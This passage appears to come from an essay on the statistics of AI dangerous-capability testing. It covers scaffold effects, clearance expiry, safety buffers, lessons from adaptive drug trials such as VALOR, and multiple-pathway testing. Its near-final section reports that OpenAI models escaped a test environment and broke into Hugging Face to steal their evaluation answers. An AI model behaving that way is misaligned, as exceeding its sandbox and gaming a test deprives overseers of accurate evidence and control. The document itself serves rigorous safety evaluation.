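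*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on the same tasks with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold allows. When two teams test different models, each with its own best scaffold, nobody can tell how much of the gap in their scores comes from the models. The paper notes that, for this reason, METR's researchers treat their time-horizon estimates as reasonable lower bounds.

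Anthropic's RNA test of Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar problem. The second version added graded reports, more time and more tokens at once, so it is unclear how much of the model's improvement came from the reports.

### Clearances that expire

If a better method can appear at any time, a clearance needs to include a list of the methods that were tried. If the evaluator reports only "we found no sign of the capability," later readers can't tell whether a new scaffold has already been tested. The evaluator could list the methods in the order of testing, with the date, number of attempts and score for each. Others could then also check whether the best score was still rising when testing stopped.

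A clearance could also carry an expiry date. Suppose an evaluator tried 20 methods, and outsiders publish two new ones each month. If every method is equally likely to be the best, the chance that at least one new method beats all 20 is 9% after one month, 23% after three and 55% after a year. An evaluator who can accept a risk of about one in four would retest after three months. If methods are improving, the date should be earlier. If the model's best score was far below the threshold, it could be later, because a new method would have to be much better to matter.

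In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to retest its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, which is another reason for short dates. Most of that progress comes from new models, not from new methods for old ones. But a stronger model can write better scaffolds and prompts for a weaker one, so an old model may become more useful to attackers as the newest models improve.

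Retesting every old model with every new method would be expensive. An evaluator could start with the models that came closest to a threshold and are still available. UK AISI found that older models gain less than newer ones from larger token budgets, which suggests they may have less hidden ability. But a new scaffold might have a different effect from extra tokens. A sensible compromise might be to try each new method on a few old models of different kinds and run the full test on the others only if one of those models improves.

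Retesting is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. But a developer can't recall weights it has released, so the evaluator has to account for future elicitation methods before the release.

### Safety buffers

A developer can make that allowance with a safety buffer, adding safeguards at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

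In the running example, the evaluator might require a success rate below 2% instead of 5%. That would allow for a future method that multiplies the success rate by 2.5, and it would raise the number of straight failures needed from 59 to 149. But the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo multiplied its success rate by 14. To allow for another such increase, the evaluator would have to rule out a success rate of 0.35% or higher, which takes about 850 straight failures. Nearly any useful model might fail to meet that standard on tasks that resemble ordinary work.

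Using a buffer also assumes that a new method will multiply an existing success rate. If the model lacks a tool that the task requires, its rate is zero, and evaluators can't predict from any number of failures what will happen when someone supplies the tool. They can handle some of these cases by supplying the obvious tools themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor how customers use a model could manage with smaller buffers, since they might spot a dangerous enhancement and block it. Developers can't do this for a stolen model or one with open weights.

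### Attackers have limits too

The best possible elicitation method matters only if an attacker can find and use it. Attackers have limited money and time, and they also face diminishing returns. In tests by Wei and colleagues, extra attempts and longer runs helped, but each addition helped less than the one before.

Some targets also don't allow many tries. Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments that an attacker can reset and ones where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can start again after every failure, but a live website may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. An attack with a 5% success rate will probably fail if it gets only one attempt, and the failure may alert the defenders.

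This limits attempts more than methods. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker can study a target, build a copy and improve the agent on the copy before trying the real thing. Practicing on a copy works especially well for hacking because the attacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked. Making a weapon in a laboratory gives slower and less certain feedback, so an attacker would have more trouble telling which methods work better.

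The evaluator can also use the limits to choose k. If a lone attacker might try two methods that the evaluator didn't, the chance that one of them beats all 20 of the evaluator's methods is 9%, assuming the attacker's ideas are no better than the evaluator's. This fits Redwood Research's view that testers need only match the people they stand in for.

But attackers can also use what other people publish. A lone attacker who starts two years after the evaluation will have access to every scaffold made public in those two years, and may need no new ideas. An evaluator who relies on the attacker's limits should therefore count the methods the attacker could download as well as those the attacker could invent, and repeat the count when the clearance expires.

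## Should testing be extended when a result lands near the threshold?

Suppose the evaluator in the running example presumes the model is dangerous and plans to clear it after 59 straight failures, but attempt 40 succeeds. One success in 59 attempts can't rule out a 5% success rate, because a model with that rate would succeed at most once in 59 attempts about 20% of the time. The developer points out that one success in 93 attempts would rule out 5%, and asks the evaluator to run 34 more.

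The request sounds reasonable, but it raises the risk of a false clearance. A model with a true rate of 5% can now pass in either of two ways:

- It fails all of the first 59 attempts. The chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%.
- It succeeds exactly once in the first 59 attempts (59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸, or 15.06%) and then fails the next 34 (0.95³⁴, or 17.48%). The chance of both is 2.63%.

The two-step evaluator has about a 7.5% chance of clearing such a model, although each test looks valid on its own. An evaluator who had planned 93 attempts from the start would have only a 5.0% chance. The difference comes from models that fail the first 59 attempts but would succeed at least twice in the next 34. The two-step evaluator clears these models after 59 attempts, while the longer plan would catch them.

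Further extensions make this worse. If the evaluator keeps going until the model passes, allowing one success by attempt 93, two by 124, three by 153 and four by 181, a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 12% chance of passing. Starting again from zero doesn't solve the problem either, since two separate tries at 59 straight failures give the same model about a 9.5% chance.

### The promising zone

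Drug companies also want more data when a trial is close to success. Changing the number of patients partway through a trial is called sample-size re-estimation. In one form, investigators recalculate the sample size if patients' results vary more than expected, without looking at which group is ahead. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, cites work showing that this form barely affects the false-positive rate.

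Using the observed effect is riskier. Mehta and Pocock (2011), in *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising*, divide interim results into three zones by conditional power. The trial keeps its original size in the unfavourable zone, where success looks unlikely, and in the favourable zone, where it already looks likely. In the promising zone between them, the investigators add enough patients to raise conditional power to a target such as 80%, up to a set maximum.

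The next table shows what happens if investigators look at the results halfway through the trial with 90% power, double its size, and still use the ordinary critical value of 1.96 at the end.

| Halfway z | Chance of success on the current trend: original size | Doubled | Chance that a useless drug passes: original size | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 34% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 1.2 | 36% | 69% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
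| 1.6 | 67% | 92% | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 89% | 99% | 22.0% | 13.4% |

Doubling a trial's size makes a useless drug more likely to pass after a poor start and less likely to pass after a good one. Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that any increase in size avoids raising the false positive rate if conditional power on the current trend is above 50%. At exactly 50%, the trial is on pace to finish with a z of 1.96. A useless drug ahead of that pace got there by luck, which more patients will tend to dilute, while one behind it gains more time to catch up.

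Mehta and Pocock extended the safe range below 50% for trials that add enough patients. In their example, a schizophrenia trial with 442 patients and an interim look after 208, the range began at 36.5% and the trial could grow to 884. At 36.5%, a useless drug has about a 5.6% chance of passing with either 442 or 884 patients, but a 5.8% chance with 600.

### Combination tests

Combination tests protect the error rate in any zone, however many patients the investigators add. The investigators calculate one p-value from the patients before the increase and another from the patients after it, then combine the two by a rule they fixed before the trial. This works because, if the drug is useless, the second p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the increase.

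One such rule, which Bauer and Köhne proposed in 1994, multiplies the p-values. For a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the drug passes if the product is below about 0.0038. Another rule converts each p-value to a z and adds them with preset weights. With equal weights and a z of 1.6 at the halfway point, the second part of the trial must produce a z of at least 1.17. A useless drug does that 12.1% of the time, whether the second part has the planned number of patients or three times as many. The drawback is that if the second part is tripled, its patients make up three-quarters of the trial but carry only half the weight.

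The same protection is available for unplanned changes. *Conditional Power and Friends* (2020) explains the conditional error principle, under which the new design must not give a useless drug a better chance of passing than the old design gave it at the moment of the change. For the evaluator with one success in 59 attempts, the old plan had no chance left of clearing the model, so the principle allows no extension.

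An evaluator who started with a more generous plan has some scope to extend testing. Suppose the plan was to clear the model if four or fewer of 181 attempts succeed, and two of the first 60 have succeeded. The model can then pass only with at most two successes in the remaining 121 attempts, which a model with a 5% success rate would achieve 5.5% of the time. The evaluator may replace that requirement with at most three successes in the next 150 attempts, which a 5% model also meets 5.5% of the time. This raises a 1% model's chance of passing from 88% to 94%.

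### The VALOR trial

VALOR tested vosaroxin, a chemotherapy drug from Sunesis Pharmaceuticals, in patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. All received an older drug, cytarabine, with either vosaroxin or a placebo. According to *Vosaroxin plus cytarabine versus placebo plus cytarabine* (Ravandi, Ritchie and colleagues, 2015), the plan was to observe 375 deaths among 450 patients, which gave 90% power to detect an increase in median survival from five months to seven.

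That hoped-for effect came from an earlier study without a control group, so Sunesis planned an interim review. Once about half the target number of deaths had occurred, the monitoring board could stop the trial, continue it as planned or raise the target by 50%, to 562 deaths. The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal Assessment report* (2017) gives the interim results from September 2012 as a median survival of 8.3 months with vosaroxin and 6.0 without it, and a hazard ratio of 0.76. If that trend continued, the original trial had roughly an 80% chance of success and the larger one about 93%. The board recommended the increase.

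Outsiders could infer something about the data from the decision. Xconomy's *Sunesis Waits Out Suspenseful Final Year of Pivotal Leukemia Trial* (2013) reported that some investors took the expansion as a bad sign. The board's "promising" verdict also triggered a $25 million payment to Sunesis from an investment firm, in return for a share of future sales.

The final results, from 711 patients, were weaker. Median survival was 7.5 months with vosaroxin and 6.1 without it, and the hazard ratio was 0.87. The one-sided p-value was 0.0305, above the 0.0247 threshold for significance. The published figures imply a hazard ratio of only about 0.92 for the deaths after the interim analysis.

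The test used preset weights, which gave the first stage about half the influence although it contained only about a third of the deaths. Presetting the weights kept the error rate at its intended level. The extra weight on the first stage also happened to favour vosaroxin, because the early results were better. An ordinary test of the same data would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

Ravandi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that vosaroxin prolonged survival, citing a planned supporting analysis with a two-sided p-value of 0.024 and a larger benefit in patients aged 60 or over. The European Medicines Agency said the trial had formally failed and that Sunesis hadn't planned a confirmatory test in older patients. Its scientific committee considered the drug not approvable for that group on the evidence submitted. The regulator's view seems sounder, since a company that can choose among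 analyses after a near miss gets extra chances to pass. The extension worked as intended by giving a more precise estimate of the effect, which turned out smaller than the interim result had suggested.

### Are these designs efficient?

A design that controls false positives can still use patients inefficiently. Jennison and Turnbull (2015), in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, found that extra patients often add the most power for interim results outside the range where the ordinary final test remains valid. They also criticised choosing the sample size to reach a fixed conditional power under the current trend, because this leads to very large increases for a narrow range of results, while moderate increases over a wider range work better. They thought the broad framework was valuable if investigators avoided these problems.

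Most sponsors would do better to plan for a large trial and stop early when the results allow it, according to earlier work that Mehta and Pocock called "of great theoretical interest but of limited practical value" for companies. Jennison says familiar group-sequential designs provide almost all of the available savings.

Hsiao, Liu and Mehta replied in *Optimal promising zone designs* (2018) with the example of a pancreatic cancer trial that could grow from 280 events (cancer progressions or deaths) to 420. The best design by Jennison and Turnbull's standard had 2 to 3 percentage points more power than their own design at the same average size. But it would sometimes add 140 events only to raise the chance of success from 16% to 39%, which they thought few sponsors would pay for. Their design adds events only if doing so brings conditional power, the chance of success given the interim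 data, to at least 80%. They calculated conditional power for the smallest effect that would matter to patients, which avoids relying on a noisy interim estimate.

They acknowledge that the choice depends on the sponsor. A large company running many trials may want the most power overall, whereas a small company with one drug may care more about its chances of success once it has seen the interim result. The case for the promising zone therefore depends largely on how companies raise money. According to *A systematic review of the “promising zone” design*, the case is also stronger when results arrive slowly, because a group-sequential trial may have recruited most of its patients before it has enough data to stop.

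Neither reason applies to an evaluator whose software scores each attempt within hours. Such an evaluator can follow Jennison and Turnbull's advice to plan for the largest number of attempts that might be necessary and stop early if the results are clear.

### Writing the extension into the plan

The evaluator in the 59-attempt example can allow a second stage if the plan includes it from the start and keeps the total risk within 5%. *A Practical Guide to Optimal Adaptive Two‐Stage Designs for Various Endpoint Types* describes the general pattern. Investigators fix the size of the first stage and the results that end the trial there. For every other interim result, they fix the size of the second stage and the result it must reach.

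| Plan | Chance of clearing a 5% model | Chance of clearing a 1% model |
|---|---|---|
| 59 attempts, no successes | 4.8% | 55% |
| The same, extended to 93 after one success | 7.5% | 79% |
| The same, extended to 149 after one success | 5.0% | 69% |
| 70 attempts, extended to 100 after one success | 4.9% | 75% |
| 93 attempts, up to one success | 5.0% | 76% |

All the extended plans clear the model only if the extra attempts fail. Keeping the first stage at 59 attempts uses up nearly the whole 5% allowance, so the second stage must run to 149. Raising the first stage to 70 leaves more of the allowance for later. For a 1% model, that plan takes about 80 attempts on average and does almost as well as the fixed plan of 93.

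### Which near misses need more testing?

In these plans, a near miss leads to safeguards, so the developer has a strong reason to ask for more attempts. The incentive reverses if the evaluator presumes the model is acceptable. In the 132-attempt plan, four successes raise the alarm and three clear the model, even though three give a likelihood ratio of 0.61, which is very weak evidence of safety. A developer whose model has been cleared has no reason to ask for an extension, so the plan has to require one.

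Suppose that after a borderline result the evaluator must run 60 more attempts, and clears the model only if at most one of them succeeds:

| When the evaluator extends | Chance of clearing a 5% model | False alarms for a 1% model | Average extra attempts for a 1% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.9% | 4.4% | 0 |
| After three successes | 4.9% | 5.7% | 6 |
| After two or three successes | 2.6% | 8.5% | 20 |

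This kind of extension can't increase false clearances, because a model has to pass both the original test and the new one. Extending after three successes halves false clearances and adds six attempts on average. If a false clearance is much worse than needless safeguards, testing should also be extended after two successes, even though a drug trial might treat such a weak result as unfavourable.

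A zone based on encouraging interim results would exclude a dangerous model that happens to fail its early attempts. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design* (2011) warns of a similar problem in clinical trials, which can have high conditional power whenever they continue and still miss too many effective drugs overall, because some do badly in a small first stage.

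### More attempts or a better method?

Extra attempts test only the set-up that the evaluator already has. Suppose the model's true success rate is 2%. The plan with 70 or 100 attempts would clear the model 43% of the time, and the plan with 181 attempts would clear it 70% of the time. If a better scaffold tripled the success rate to 6%, a modest gain compared with the fourteenfold one for GPT-4 Turbo, the shorter plan would clear the model only 2% of the time with that scaffold. Putting the extra effort into attempts with the old scaffold makes the evaluator more likely to clear a model that one improvement would make dangerous.

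The tester can look for that improvement by comparing the transcript of the single success with those of the failures. The success proves that the set-up can work, which 59 failures wouldn't have done. If the comparison suggests a fix, the tester should make it before paying for more attempts. If it doesn't, it is better to run more attempts, which are often cheap. At AISI's average cost of about $10 for a long run, 34 more would cost $340, far less than a week of an expert's time.

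An evaluator who changes the scaffold at attempt 60 can't rely on pooled results from before and after the change, even with a combination test. A low combined p-value would show only that the success rate is below 5% with at least one of the two scaffolds, and an attacker would use whichever works better. The evaluator therefore still has to count the new scaffold's results separately.

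## When can testing stop if there are many ways to cause harm?

The running example has one task, but a capability threshold usually covers many. The Frontier Model Forum lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour among the dangers developers test for, and an attacker could pursue each in several ways. Suppose the evaluator identifies ten pathways to harm and gives each its own proxy task, with the same rates as before. The model is dangerous if it succeeds on at least 5% of attempts at any of the ten tasks.

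### Several endpoints in one trial

Drug trials face a similar problem because a disease can harm patients in several ways. An endpoint is an outcome a trial measures, such as survival or pain. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the right analysis depends on how many endpoints a drug has to improve.

A burn treatment might count as effective if it either speeds healing or reduces scarring. But each extra endpoint raises the risk of a false positive, much as each extra arm does in a platform trial. With a one-sided alpha of 2.5% on each of ten independent endpoints, a useless drug has a 22% chance of passing at least one.

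Suppose a trial has four endpoints with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.045, and a total alpha of 5%. Investigators could correct for the extra chances in several ways:

- **Bonferroni** requires a p-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, for each endpoint. Two pass.
- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first failure. All four pass.
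- **A fixed sequence** tests each endpoint at the full 5%, in an order chosen beforehand, and also stops at the first failure. If the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59, a p-value of 0.001 on the next one doesn't count.

Gatekeeping extends the fixed sequence to groups of endpoints. For example, investigators might test the secondary endpoints only if the primary ones pass.

Other drugs have to succeed on every endpoint. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. These co-primary endpoints need no correction for multiple testing because a useless drug gets no extra chance to pass. But effective drugs fail more often. If a trial has 80% power on each of two independent endpoints, its power on both is 64%. The FDA suggests raising the power on each to about 90%, and rejects loosening alpha to 6% or 7% to compensate.

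Investigators can also merge several outcomes into one composite endpoint. Anderson and colleagues describe a trial of a drug for patients having a blocked heart artery widened. The trial counted a death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure as the same event. This helps when each event is rare, but the total can mislead. In a trial of the kidney drug losartan, 52% of the first events were doublings in the blood level of a chemical that signals kidney damage, and only 29% were deaths. The FDA warns that a composite can improve while its most serious part gets worse.

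### Ruling out every pathway

Clearing a model is like approving the migraine drug, since the model has to pass on every pathway. Berger (1980) set out the general argument in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using upholstery fabric as an example. The buyer tests a fabric against nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, each at the 5% level, and accepts it only if it passes all nine.

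The buyer's risk stays at 5% because the buyer accepts a fabric that burns too easily only if the fire test wrongly passes it, and the other eight tests can only make acceptance less likely. This holds no matter how the nine properties are related. For the same reason, trying more elicitation methods doesn't raise the risk of a false clearance.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union, that the fabric fails at least one standard, and the alternative is an intersection, that it meets them all. For the evaluator, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous on at least one pathway. If passing requires 59 straight failures on each pathway, a model with a 5% success rate on one pathway and no ability on the others passes 4.8% of the time. With a 5% rate on two independent pathways, it passes 0.2% of the time.

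Drug companies use this test to check whether a new drug disturbs the heartbeat. The QT interval is part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and lengthening it can lead to a fatal irregular rhythm. ICH (2014) judges a drug by its largest average effect at any time after the dose, compared with placebo. In *A Thorough QT Study to Assess the Effects of Milvexian*, Zannikos, Park and colleagues (2026) tested milvexian, a drug meant to prevent blood clots, at two doses and 26 time points. They had to rule out a lengthening of 10 milliseconds at every time point, and ran each test at the 5% level with no correction for multiple testing. The highest upper confidence limit was 5.2 milliseconds.

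The same trial needed a correction for its positive control, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval. Showing an effect of more than 5 milliseconds at any one of four time points would have been enough, so Zannikos and colleagues divided the 5% error rate by four. The antibiotic met that threshold at all four time points.

### What an all-clear costs

The intersection-union test protects the public, but it makes it hard for developers to get an acceptable model cleared. If such a model has a 90% chance of passing on each of ten independent pathways, it passes on all ten only 35% of the time. The evaluator can fix this by running more attempts and allowing a few successes. The next table assumes that the model's success rate is 1% on every pathway, and every plan in it keeps the risk of false clearance below 5%.

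| Attempts per pathway | Successes allowed | Chance of passing one pathway | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 25% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 69% |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 91% |

With the 59-attempt plan, almost every model would need safeguards, so the tests would waste money. A 91% chance of passing takes 2,340 attempts in total, or about $23,000 at AISI's average cost of $10 per long run. That is affordable for software tasks but not for tasks that need a laboratory or expert graders.

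QT trials also need more participants when they must rule out harm at several time points. In *Cardiac safety of indacaterol in healthy subjects*, a trial of a lung drug, the investigators calculated that they needed 102 people per group to rule out a concerning QT lengthening at all ten time points, assuming a true lengthening of 5 milliseconds at four of them. Using their figures, about 60 per group would give 80% power at just one of those four.

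### When a correction is necessary

In their ICML paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Whether an evaluator needs them depends on what it claims. The claim that all ten capabilities are absent needs no correction, as Berger's argument shows. But a correction matters if the evaluator publishes ten separate verdicts and the developer uses them to decide which safeguards to drop. If the model is dangerous on all ten independent pathways, and each test has a 4.8% chance of error, the evaluator will wrongly declare at least one capability absent 39% of the time.

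A Bonferroni correction for ten pathways tests each at 0.5%, which raises the requirement from 59 straight failures to 104:

| Claim | Method | Straight failures per pathway | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are absent | No correction | 59 | 590 |
| Separate verdicts, in a fixed order | Stop at the first pathway that fails | 59 | 590 |
| Separate verdicts, in any order | Holm | 59 to 104 | 883 |
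| Separate verdicts, in any order | Bonferroni | 104 | 1,040 |

The fixed order avoids the correction because the evaluator can't make a false claim without first wrongly clearing the earliest dangerous pathway on the list. But if the evaluator fails to clear an early pathway, the later ones are left without a verdict.

The original Simes test is less useful here. It combines the p-values to test the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are present. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one is absent, so the other nine could still be present. Hochberg's method builds on Simes's result and can support a separate conclusion about each capability, but the FDA notes that its error rate can exceed the intended level when some results are negatively correlated.

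An evaluator may still think 5% is too high a risk of false clearance for a weapon that could kill millions. That is a good reason to use a stricter level, regardless of the number of pathways. The evaluator can also vary the level by severity, requiring 59 straight failures on most pathways and 90 on the worst, which reduces the risk on those to 1%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide a danger if the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction in an early study of whether a language model made people more accurate at planning biological threats. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that the study had one obvious question, so the correction understated the risk. He argued that a single test of all the accuracy scores combined would have been statistically significant. The objection seems right, since the correction guards against false alarms,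 which matter less here than missed dangers.

### Which pathway to test first

If testing shows that any pathway is dangerous, the evaluator can stop trying to clear the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that a success conclusively establishes that the model can do the task. In the running example, however, even an acceptable model occasionally succeeds, so the evaluator should wait for stronger evidence, such as two successes within eight attempts on the SPRT chart.

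A proxy is also easier than the real task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, which evaluators can use in place of watching an amateur build a weapon. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* says that failing an easy test suggests a model is safe, but passing one leaves the danger largely uncertain, so companies move on to harder tests.

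Easy tests and cheap tests are therefore sensible places to start. Suppose one pathway costs $590 to test and has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and another costs $50,000 and has a 30% chance. If the evaluator stops at the first danger, and the tests always detect it, starting with the cheap pathway costs about $45,600 on average, compared with $50,400 for the reverse order. In general, the evaluator should start with the pathway that has the highest chance of danger per dollar.

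Better predictions would improve this ordering. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that researchers used a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses to predict its success on unfamiliar tasks. But an evaluator who always tests the most likely pathway may neglect unlikely catastrophes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do.

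An evaluator can reasonably stop testing after finding one dangerous capability if every pathway to harm calls for the same safeguards, such as better protection against theft. If each pathway needs its own safeguards, the evaluator has to test the others too, because a filter for biology questions, for example, won't prevent a cyberattack.

For some models, trying to rule out every dangerous capability may not be worthwhile. If an evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous on each of ten independent pathways to harm, the chance that it is dangerous on none of them is only 11%. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that systems able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capability, such as the ability to copy themselves across the internet at a profit. For such a system, a developer would do better to spend the testing budget on safeguards.

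### Correlated pathways and pooled results

Pathways often share skills, so a model that writes good code may do well on several kinds of cyberattack, and one that can't plan may fail at all of them. This overlap makes an acceptable model more likely to be cleared on every pathway. If being cleared on one pathway guaranteed being cleared on the rest, its chance of clearing all ten would rise from 35% to 90%.

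Correlation is more worrying when the same mistake by the evaluator affects the tests for several pathways. For example, a broken scaffold could make a dangerous model look safe on all ten tests. Each pathway needs its own positive control, because a scaffold that works for hacking may be useless for biology.

ICH adds that if the control drug lengthens the QT interval by far more than 5 milliseconds, the trial may not have shown that it can detect an effect as small as 5. Likewise, a control model's success on 60% of attempts is little evidence that a scaffold could reveal a weak ability.

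An evaluator who pools results across similar pathways to save attempts could miss a dangerous one. Suppose nine pathways have no successes in 59 attempts each, and the tenth has four, a rate of 6.8%. The rate for all 590 attempts is 0.7%. If the evaluator gives that average as much weight as 100 attempts, the estimate for the tenth pathway falls to 2.9%, below the danger level. Pooling caused a similar error in the aducanumab trials, where the poor results of one trial lowered the forecast for the other.

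Pooling can work if the results have a known relationship. Zannikos and colleagues also fitted a line relating the QT interval to the amount of milvexian in the blood, using 4,630 measurements. For the lower dose, this put the upper limit at 2.5 milliseconds at the typical peak concentration, compared with 5.2 milliseconds for the worst single time point. They first checked four assumptions, including that the relationship was linear and that the effect wasn't delayed. The results for ten pathways to harm have no comparable known relationship. The evaluator can use pooled results to decide where to test next, but should clear each pathway based only on attempts at that pathway.

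### Pathways nobody listed

If a model is tested on ten pathways to harm and shows no dangerous capability on any of them, the results rule out only those ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that thresholds can be quite abstract, and that turning them into suitable tests takes an enormous amount of threat modelling, or imagining how an attack might happen. Models can also find routes that testers did not list. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own cyber evaluation.

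Statistics can help a little in estimating how many pathways to harm have been missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and two teams could do the same with lists of pathways. If one team lists 12, the other lists 10 and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. The estimate will be too low if some pathways are hard for anyone to think of, which is quite likely.

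*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Testers can sometimes get a guarantee about average performance across several settings, and the number of tests needed depends on how much the settings differ. For claims that a rule holds in every case, the paper proves that testing a system only by its inputs and outputs cannot, in general, be enough.

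The claim that a model can't cause serious harm in any way is of that kind, so an evaluator should name the pathways a clearance covers. Even after all ten tests come back clean, the developer should also keep protections that don't depend on the pathway, such as securing the weights and monitoring use.
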